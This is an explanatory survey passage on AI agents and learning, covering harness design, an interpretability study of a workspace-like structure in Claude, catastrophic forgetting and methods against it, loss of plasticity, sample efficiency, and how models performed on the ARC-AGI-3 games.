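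These results come from one run on each set of puzzles. A full run cost about $2,400, so Land did not test the system with each part removed. He also tuned the system on the public puzzles, although its score there, 76.1%, was only about three points higher than on the unpublished ones. Part of that difference may be due to the privacy settings for the official run, which prevented the system from testing and revising the programs it wrote.

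An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle also suits a bare model unusually well, since it fits into one context window and requires nothing learned from other puzzles. The invoice agent, by contrast, could not run the tests without a harness. Sumers and colleagues report that Voyager did worse when its developers removed its library of skills. On ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark that requires a series of actions, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on which of two harnesses it used. The structure around a model probably matters more as tasks get longer and depend on more information from outside the model.

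The choice of model also matters. GPT-2 could not support a language agent without extra reinforcement learning to choose its actions, and Sumers and colleagues thought that only GPT-4 had begun to evaluate its own work somewhat reliably. A critic based on an earlier model would therefore have been of little use, however well the loop around it was designed.

A stronger model can also take over work that once needed outside code. Current reasoning models can try one approach in their chain of thought, find a problem and go back to try another, much as Tree of Thoughts did with a separate search program. Sumers and colleagues imagined a future model that would list its possible actions, simulate their results and keep its whole history in a very long context, or perhaps do all this without writing any of it down. It is therefore hard to give a lasting figure for how much of a system's ability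 comes from the structure around the model. Burnell and colleagues add that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and that the model may be hard to separate from the rest of the system.

### Structure inside the network

Some of the structure may already be inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for it in Anthropic's Claude models, drawing on global workspace theory. The theory holds that the brain contains many specialized processes that work mostly in isolation, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can use.

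A Transformer processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and after the last layer the model converts this list into probabilities for the next token. The researchers wanted to know which words an intermediate list was ready to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer *l*, they calculated:

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

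Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the list at layer *l* for token *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the list after the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a tiny change in the first list alters the second. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts so that the result reflects the model's general readiness to produce a word, not the context of one sentence. Their method, the Jacobian lens, multiplies an intermediate list by *J*(*l*) and then applies the model's usual final step to give a score for every word in its vocabulary. Each word corresponds to a direction in the model's internal states. They define the J-space as the states that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

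In one test, researchers told a language model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, and while it did so, "orange" was the highest-scoring word in several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the text it wrote.

To check that these internal words affect what the model does, the researchers changed them. They asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby. Across 14 categories, swaps like this moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. They then split the model's full internal representation of a concept into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The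 inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the representation's variance, a measure of its size. Swapping only this part worked 59% of the time, while swapping the rest worked 5% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French, and named the franc as the country's currency before the euro. When it continued the passage, however, it still wrote in Spanish. The model seems to use one shared representation to answer several kinds of deliberate question, but can do the routine work of continuing a text without it. According to Anthropic, blocking the J-space left Claude able to converse normally but without its more complex abilities.

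This resembles the Common Model of Cognition, in which the parts of a mind communicate almost entirely through working memory. People designed that arrangement in Soar and ACT-R, but Claude seems to have developed it during training, probably because it was useful for prediction and reasoning. The finding weakens the case that developers must build a shared workspace by hand, although some researchers, including LeCun, still favour designing an agent's modules.

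This evidence has important limits. The lens finds only concepts named by a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues say it gives an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace. They chose these representations for their effect on the model's words, so we would expect changing them to change what the model reports. The representations' effect on reasoning is stronger evidence. Most of the work was on Anthropic's own models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

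Two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory were enthusiastic but listed several differences from the brain in their contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They note that loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, while a Transformer passes through its layers once for each token. Writing one token after another creates a kind of loop, but the model stops when it has nothing to write. The J-space also seems to hold about six separate ideas, compared with three or four in human working memory, and it is not yet clear that ideas compete to enter it as sharply as they do in the brain. The two neuroscientists suggested experiments to Anthropic during the research, and the results support their own theory, so their assessment is not fully independent. Researchers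 at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, were less sure about parts of the case for a workspace.

The J-space also has no lasting memory, since its contents depend on the text in the current context. Akinrele and colleagues find the same limitation in current agents, whose memory remains largely outside the model.

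## Continual learning and long-term memory

A company could put an agent's memory inside the model by training it further on each day's work. The invoice agent would then account for London time without reading a note. But training a network on new material often destroys some of its existing abilities. Researchers first described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks in the late 1980s, and it still happens in large language models.

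### Why a network forgets

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*. Its error is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* − 3)² on task B, so it solves A at *w* = 1 and B at *w* = 3. Training on A brings the weight to 1. If the developer then trains on B alone, each step moves the weight towards 3. With a typical step size, it might go to 1.4, then 1.72, and so on. At *w* = 3, the error on B is 0, but the error on A has risen to 4. Training did not penalise this rise because the loss measured only the error on B.

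A real network has billions of weights, but many abilities share the same ones, so a change that helps with one can damage another. The problem mostly goes away if the developer mixes examples of both tasks together, because each step then takes account of both. That requires keeping the old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a way to manage without them, which they called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns B, it minimizes:

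total loss = loss on B + Σ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

Here *w*ᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, *a*ᵢ is its value after task A, and Σ sums over all the weights. *F*ᵢ estimates how much weight *i* matters to A from how sharply A's error rises when the weight changes. The developer sets λ to control how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to A.

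In the one-weight example, *F* is 2, the second derivative of (*w* − 1)². With λ = 1, the penalty is (*w* − 1)² and the total loss is (*w* − 3)² + (*w* − 1)². The total is lowest at *w* = 2, where the error is 1 on each task. With λ = 9, the weight settles at 1.2, where the error is 0.04 on A but 3.24 on B. No value of λ solves both tasks. This is an example of the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which a system must change to learn new tasks but forgets old ones if it changes too easily. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces the dilemma to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s.

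Adding weights can resolve the conflict. Suppose a second weight, *v*, does not affect task A and starts at 0, while task B needs *w* + *v* = 3. Training on B alone moves both weights equally, to *w* = 2 and *v* = 1, and leaves an error of 1 on A. Elastic weight consolidation puts a spring on *w* but none on *v*, so only *v* moves, and the network solves both tasks at *w* = 1 and *v* = 2. Equal springs on both weights would leave an error of about 0.44 on each task. The method therefore depends on the network having spare weights and on *F* identifying them correctly.

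Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier shuffles. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved them but left the network too little freedom to learn new ones. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. The team also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. With ordinary training, the total score across the games never reached 1, while with elastic weight consolidation the network learned several games. The network also had other help, including a component that recognized which game it was playing and a few weights reserved for each game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025)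 repeated the digit tests in a paper with the same title and also found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

The method is harder to apply to an assistant in daily use, because it measures each weight's importance when one task ends and another begins, and a stream of conversations has no such boundaries. Each task also adds constraints on the weights, leaving the network less freedom to change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured a similar limit in language models whose weights could move only within fixed bounds. After four successive updates, the model kept 31% of its recall of the first. Each update also left less room for the next, and at that rate twelve updates would use up 90% of the model's total capacity to learn this way.

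### Fast and slow learning in the brain

People forget too, but learning the piano doesn't make them forget how to drive. One explanation is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and colleagues set out in 1995. In *Teaching AI to learn*, the news site Transformer describes how the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, quickly stores a new experience in a group of neurons that overlaps little with those holding other memories. The neocortex changes slowly and builds general knowledge from many experiences. According to the theory, the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the neocortex, which gradually combines them with existing knowledge.

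The neocortex also seems to protect what it has learned. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged for months while it learns other things. When experimenters selectively erased the enlarged connections, the mouse lost the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues modelled their method, which holds important network weights near their old values, on this finding.

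In a language model with a harness, the context window and saved notes roughly correspond to the hippocampus, and the weights to the neocortex. But no routine process moves lessons from the notes into the weights.

### Replay, added weights and learning during use

Replay imitates the brain's solution most directly. The developer trains all the weights on new examples mixed with stored old ones, or with imitations of the old ones that the network generates. In the one-weight example, an equal mixture brings *w* to 2, as the spring did. Replay usually works well, but the number of memories to store and revisit grows with the number of tasks. The computer scientist Christopher Kanan, whose laboratory works on replay, told Quanta in *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better* that it isn't a very satisfying solution. An artificial network has to keep something about every concept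 it has learned, whereas people probably replay only fairly recent experiences. A hospital might also not be allowed to keep the records its model would need to replay.

A developer can also keep the old weights fixed and add new ones. The most popular way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of a model has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million in all. LoRA leaves this table unchanged and adds to it the product of two narrow tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Training on new examples changes only these 131,072 extra weights, less than 1% of the original number. The developer can restore the old model by removing them.

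But separate additions don't combine into one growing body of knowledge. Something has to choose the right one for each request, and a question that draws on two of them may get a poor answer. If the developer merges them into the main weights, they can interfere with each other again. Each addition also has limited capacity. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. A related approach trains a small selection of the existing weights, ideally ones that the new material uses heavily and the old material hardly uses. It fails when old and new knowledge depend on the same weights, which is likely when they concern the same subject.

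In test-time training, some of a model's weights change while it is in use. The model learns from the text it is reading, as it did in pretraining. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a main model whose weights stay fixed. The worse the memory network predicts a passage, the more its weights change to reduce the error. Titans can therefore store the gist of a long text without keeping every token available, but the small network has limited capacity, and the surprising statements it stores may be false.

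Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) extends this to several speeds. Its Hope model contains a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates, so short-lived information and lasting knowledge are stored separately. This is closer to the division between hippocampus and neocortex, but with more than two levels. Several of the paper's tests measure how well a model uses long documents, including medical records and research papers. Good results on these tests show that the memory works over one long input, but they are much weaker evidence that a model could learn a new job over six months and still do its old one.

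Any method that learns from users can learn harmful behavior from them, even if it forgets nothing. If a model changed its shared weights after every conversation, a group of malicious users could teach it to be racist. Developers keep weights fixed partly for safety, because they can test the model once and know that everyone will use the same one.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that has trained for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by turning ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart and was tested only on those two, so forgetting earlier tasks did not count against it. It got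 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a much simpler network with no layers between its input and output.

One cause is that some of the network's units can stop learning. Each unit combines its inputs into a single number, and a common type outputs zero whenever that number is negative. If training pushes such a unit to output zero for every example, small changes to its weights don't affect the error, so training stops adjusting them. A new network starts with small random weights and a wide variety of active units, but long training gradually reduces that variety.

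Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps restoring a network's plasticity. After each example, the program resets a tiny fraction of the least useful units to random values. The outputs of these units are initially disconnected so that they don't disturb the rest of the network. In the team's tests, plasticity then seemed to last indefinitely. A simpler method, shrinking the weights slightly and adding a little random noise, also helped substantially. The team, which included Richard Sutton, published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2024.

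Later researchers looked for networks that would not need such repairs. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that linear networks keep their plasticity however many layers they have, although they can represent only linear relationships. As a compromise, it proposes passing each unit's input through both a sine and a cosine. When one curve is flat the other is steep, so training always has a gradient to use. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical account to a literature that already proposes several competing causes of plasticity loss, including dormant units and changes in the shape of the loss function.

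Continual backpropagation leaves catastrophic forgetting largely unsolved. It resets units that currently do little, which gives the useful units some protection, but ordinary training can still overwrite them. The method could also reset a unit that an old skill depends on but the present task doesn't use.

### Teaching new facts to language models

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested continual learning directly by teaching 20 invented facts in sequence to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They merged each update into the model before starting on the next. One fact was "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They asked the model both to repeat the fact and to use it, for example by saying whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

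The model remembered far more of the earlier facts when it trained on varied examples of each one. When it trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact in two formats, it answered 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts correctly after training on the 20th. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

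A further experiment showed that whether the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how it was taught later ones. The researchers taught the model one fact, then ten others. When the later facts came as varied examples, the model answered 44 to 48% of the questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When they came as repeated statements, it answered 8 to 9%. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because repeating a sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples. The benefit of varied examples may therefore come as much from smaller weight changes as from their richer content.

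Some facts from the repeated-statement version left traces even though the model now failed every question about them. The original statement of such a fact typically kept 69% of the boost in probability that it had gained from training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. The model may have kept part of the old fact but lost the ability to retrieve it, although the evidence for this comes from the probability of one sentence per fact.

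More worryingly, the model forgot other things it knew. After it was taught 20 facts with varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Several more sophisticated methods did not prevent the forgetting either. When the researchers trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that could see the fact, retention ranged from 13% to 31%. Keeping successive LoRA updates mathematically separate raised the score on the harder questions only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

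Updating a model with a huge batch of new text works much better. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) took six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights and continued their training on educational web pages collected after their original training data ended. The smaller of two collections had 6 billion tokens, but its quality was high enough that it worked as well as a broader collection of 40 billion. When tested on questions drawn from daily news, five of the six models improved on events after their original cutoff, and five improved on earlier events. Average scores on 13 general tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

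These averages conceal changes in both directions. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, the most improved model changed 26.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B on newer events, the figures were 16.0% and 14.2%. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that guesses on true-or-false questions will often change its answers. But a better average doesn't help a company that relied on one of the answers that became wrong.

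The new web pages also contained a lot of old material. Only 30 to 40% of their addresses were new to the crawl, so the models were in effect replaying much of what they had already learned. Öncel and colleagues argue that developers would really update a model this way, and that earlier research exaggerated the danger by assuming that new data shares nothing with old. Andrew Lampinen likewise argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that the field spent years on the wrong problems. This is convincing for keeping a model up to date with the public world, but a fact about one company's server will not appear in a web crawl, nor will it come with old pages about that company.

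Models that had already trained on more text per parameter tended to learn less from the new pages, which looks like loss of plasticity. But there were only six models, and they also differed in other ways, so the pattern could have another explanation.

Researchers at Georgia Tech tried to get the benefits of a large batch of news from a small amount. Inc. Russia reports that they wrote 41 scenarios of invented events set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 football World Cup. In their method, Synapse, one language model turns each scenario into articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, which are then used to train another model. With Synapse, Gemma 3 reached 79% accuracy, compared with 54% with a strong alternative, and Llama 3.1 reached 74%, compared with 63%. The models still recalled exact numbers poorly, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane,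 and looking these up in an external store worked better. The researchers have not yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

### Whether the weights need to change

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that the field would not solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, says that models have no good mechanism for updating what they know after a failure. He says he wouldn't call a system AGI until it could work itself out of difficulties.

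Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. He has suggested two ways to achieve it. One is to train models specifically to learn from a long context. The other is to update the weights "even during the context", as Khoja and Hiscott quote him. By February 2026, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he thought the absence of human-style learning was an interesting puzzle but probably didn't matter.

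Patel presents the argument for long contexts in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees often need six months before they contribute more than they cost. If a model could keep those six months of experience in its context window and learn well enough from it, it might not need to change its weights.

A rough calculation shows how far away that is. An employee who read and heard 10,000 words an hour, eight hours a day, for 125 working days would take in 10 million words, or about 13 million tokens. When Transformer surveyed the subject, the longest context windows held one or two million tokens. A tenfold increase is quite plausible, and good notes would reduce the amount needed. But the calculation leaves out everything the employee saw, and images take many tokens. Models also tend to perform worse as the context gets longer, which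 Amodei has attributed partly to training them on shorter contexts than they later have to handle.

Patel's main objection is that a context stores experience without condensing it. The model has to keep intermediate results for every token, so its memory use keeps growing, and it cannot keep them for everything that all its users teach it. People compress their experience into something more general, which helps them in new situations. Patel also thinks the present arrangement is wasteful. He estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users, yet the models lose nearly all of what they could have learned from working in real organizations and making mistakes there.

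For individual facts, the evidence favours the context over the weights. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, the original model answered 91% of questions correctly with the relevant fact in its context, compared with 46% for facts in the weights, though its answers were marked more generously. But these experiments didn't test skills that are hard to write down, such as a surgeon's feel for tissue. A better test would put an agent with fixed weights, a long context and good notes into a job for six months and compare its improvement with that of a new employee. If the agent kept pace, AGI wouldn't require lasting weight changes, though they could still save money and memory.

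People who disagree about AGI can also agree that present methods will achieve a great deal. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks companies only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models would transform the world even if they never acquired it.

### Oak Lab and the forecast for 2026

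Sutton holds nearly the opposite view. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

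Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent's knowledge can therefore only approximate the world. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, and it has to change when the agent moves or the world changes. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, because their way of walking depended on that sense. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, a kind of learning that a page of notes seems unlikely to replace.

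The argument shows that a long-lived agent must adapt. It shows less clearly that all the agent's weights must change, because a model can also adapt to its surroundings through its context. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This claim goes well beyond the evidence, because published tests of the method mainly measured the ability to learn new tasks. Oak Lab's founders have described a goal and a research programme, but have not yet shown that the programme works at anything like the scale of a large language model.

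They do point to one product that already learns from use: Tab, a feature from the software company Cursor that suggests code as people type. Cursor collects data from Tab's many users and updates the model in batches. Javed believes Cursor's Composer model has been updated in a similar way. He counts both as continual learning, but thinks the method is inefficient for anyone who wants to teach a model something specific, because their lesson has to compete with everyone else's.

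Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Results published by late November did not support this, if "solved" means that a general model keeps learning from ordinary use and retains its old abilities. The batch updates succeeded partly by repeating old material, and teaching facts one at a time did serious damage. Long contexts and saved notes have improved enough for Douglas to claim partial success under a looser definition, and a company may have made unpublished progress.

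In two experiments from November, a model edited weights directly, which is a more unusual approach. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra change 0.016% of the weights in a much smaller model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes this as repairing a known fault. It quotes Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who thinks Astra could do it only because its training included earlier experiments by people.

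The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports the second experiment, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited itself. The model could examine its weights and test each change on practice problems, but could not use the normal training tools. Its best edit raised its score on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In the main set of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the model never had to keep an earlier improvement while adding a new one.

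## Learning a new task from little experience

Sample efficiency is how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. A system that never forgot anything could still be of little use at work if it needed a million examples to learn each job. Most people can play a new card game passably after a few hands. AI systems need far more experience than people during training, but once trained, the newest ones can learn some unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need.

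### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, thought it was a mistake to judge a machine's intelligence by its skill at particular tasks. As ARC Prize explains, developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can "buy" skill for a system, which hides how well it generalizes. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His formula averages over a range of tasks, and for each task it comes to roughly this:

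(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already knows when it starts, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from anything the system has encountered before. Suppose two programs become equally good at a card game, but one needs 50 hands of practice and the other needs 50,000. If neither knew anything useful at the start, the first scores 1,000 times higher. If the first program's developer had written a winning strategy into its code, the larger priors would cancel much of that advantage.

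Chollet defined these quantities using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can find that program, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating scores. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence.

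ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that could do all existing jobs as well as humans, but had learned them more slowly, would not meet this definition. Its slow learning would start to matter when a new kind of job appeared.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

A child hears about 100 million words by early adolescence. A large language model trains on ten trillion tokens or more, which is about 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times as many as the child hears. Patel estimates a larger gap on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he says models are a millionth as sample efficient as people during training.

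The ratio is similar for driving. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer had to log 50 supervised hours, perhaps 1,500 miles, before getting a licence in Florida. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, and billions more in simulation. But they drove many of those miles after they could drive well, so the total overstates how much practice they needed.

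One objection to these comparisons is that children start with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Newborns only minutes old prefer patterns that look like faces. But genes can hold only a tiny fraction of the information in a large body of text. Human DNA has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, some 50,000 times more. Evolution could instead have supplied a good way of learning, which might take up very little space and greatly reduce the experience a child needs.

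Children also learn from their senses. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received around 115 terabytes through the eyes, more than the model's training text. Including this visual data makes the overall comparison much less lopsided, but it does less to explain the gap in language, because children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently.

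A third objection, which Patel attributes to optimists about current methods, is that the amount of training data hardly matters. Each child has to learn to talk separately, but a developer trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. Ten trillion training tokens spread over a billion sessions come to only 10,000 tokens per session. On this view, what matters is how quickly the model learns within a session from material in its context window.

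Inefficient training is easier to justify for knowledge that everyone needs, such as English or algebra, than for a skill that only one company needs, because that company cannot share the cost with a billion other users. If the model can learn the skill within its context window, its inefficiency during training does little harm. Otherwise, the company needs a way to train the weights on very few examples.

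### Why trial and error takes so many trials

Reinforcement learning lets a system learn skills that nobody has written down, but each attempt usually provides little information. A model learning to predict text gets a correction for every token, whereas an agent that works on a task for an hour may get only a single pass or fail.

Rare rewards make this worse. If a model completes a task once in a thousand tries, there is a 99.2% chance that eight attempts all fail. Every attempt then has the same reward as the average, zero, so the simple method that compares attempts with their average doesn't change the weights.

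An agent that knows only whether it succeeded or failed can't tell which action was responsible, a difficulty known as credit assignment. If an agent orders a desk online in 40 steps and enters the wrong address at step 12, a simple learning method makes all 40 steps less likely, including the 39 correct ones. The correct steps also appear in successful orders, so these mistakes in assigning credit average out, but only over many orders.

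In the 1980s, Sutton and Andrew Barto described a way to assign credit sooner, called temporal difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate of how well things are going and corrects it at each step:

new estimate = old estimate + α (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

Here α sets the size of the correction. If a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, makes a move and then estimates it at 30%, it can lower the first estimate without waiting for the game to end. With α = 0.1 and no reward yet, the first estimate falls from 60% to 57%. Transformer notes that the brain's dopamine system seems to use the same algorithm. The agent still has to learn good estimates, and at first they may be little better than guesses.

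Exploration also takes a lot of experience. If a task takes ten steps with four choices at each, and only one sequence works, random attempts succeed about once in a million. An agent that has found one clumsy solution can also keep repeating it and never find a better one. Developers can make the agent try more varied actions, but it will then fail more often. Pretraining on text helps a great deal because a language model's first attempts are usually sensible, so it has far fewer possibilities to search.

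### Learning from the agent's own experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton think the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system trained on human text mainly learns what people already know, and that the supply of good text is running out. An agent that acts can generate new data for as long as it runs, and the data can get harder as the agent improves. Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

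"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that future agents learn from streams of experience lasting months or years. Their rewards would come from the world, not from a person's opinion of their plans. For example, a fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. It could then discover advice that works even if an expert would have rated it poorly.

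"Welcome to the Era of Experience" explains where new knowledge could come from better than it explains how an agent could learn from little experience. AlphaProof could make 100 million attempts and check each one almost immediately. A fitness plan might take three months to show an effect, and the user may also change jobs or catch flu in that time, which would make the plan's effect harder to identify.

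Patel makes a related argument about which skills current training can produce. Many researchers expect AI to progress fastest on tasks whose results can be verified. Patel says a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of an agent can attempt it from the same starting point. Coding is ideal because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project with a feature missing, and the agents can fail any number of times without affecting anyone.

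Patel offers this as one reason computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary websites and programs, has progressed more slowly than coding. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Developers can build imitation shops and email programs, though this has taken a lot of labour. He also mentions other likely causes, including a shortage of good training data with images and the amount of context that video uses.

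Results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, suggest that this obstacle is already shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own figures, with times from a simulation, and they don't show how much of the gain came from practice on imitation websites. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims further improvement in computer use for OpenAI's newer models.

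This progress is compatible with Patel's argument, since he expected computer use to improve quickly once AI could write the imitations itself. His harder cases are building a business, winning a lawsuit and running an election campaign. Each can take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election repeatedly to find out which speech won it. AI companies are betting that training on enough repeatable tasks will produce an agent that can learn these jobs while doing them. Patel considers this an open question, and there is little direct evidence so far.

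### Games without instructions

The best-known test of learning within a session is ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026. Its two predecessors used static puzzles, while this one uses games. The paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes 135 games, 25 of which are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell, but is not told what the keys do or how to win.

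The designers tried to make previous knowledge useless beyond a few basics, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and avoided copying existing games. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games in this sense, which does not mean that an average person would score 100%.

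A level's score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline, the middle result among people who finished it:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

Thinking doesn't count as an action. Using twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level, and using ten times as many earns 1%. A player can get slightly more than full marks for an efficient level, but not for a whole game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, for example, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

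For example, an agent might finish three of the five levels, using as many actions as people on the first, twice as many on the second and four times as many on the third. Its score for the game would be (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%. An agent that finished only the tutorials, as efficiently as people, would score about 7% on games of this length. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it was making almost no progress.

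### What went wrong in 160 replays

New models released over a few weeks barely changed ARC-AGI-3 scores. GPT-5.5 reached 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had coding agents compare 160 replays with a written strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had discovered by its sixth step how to rotate a container and dip it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to reproduce the picture in the corner, which was the goal.

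Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, so knowledge that usually helps a language model hindered them here. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout because the two looked slightly alike, and then wasted its actions testing rules that did not apply.

Sometimes a model finished a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept building on that theory and never recovered.

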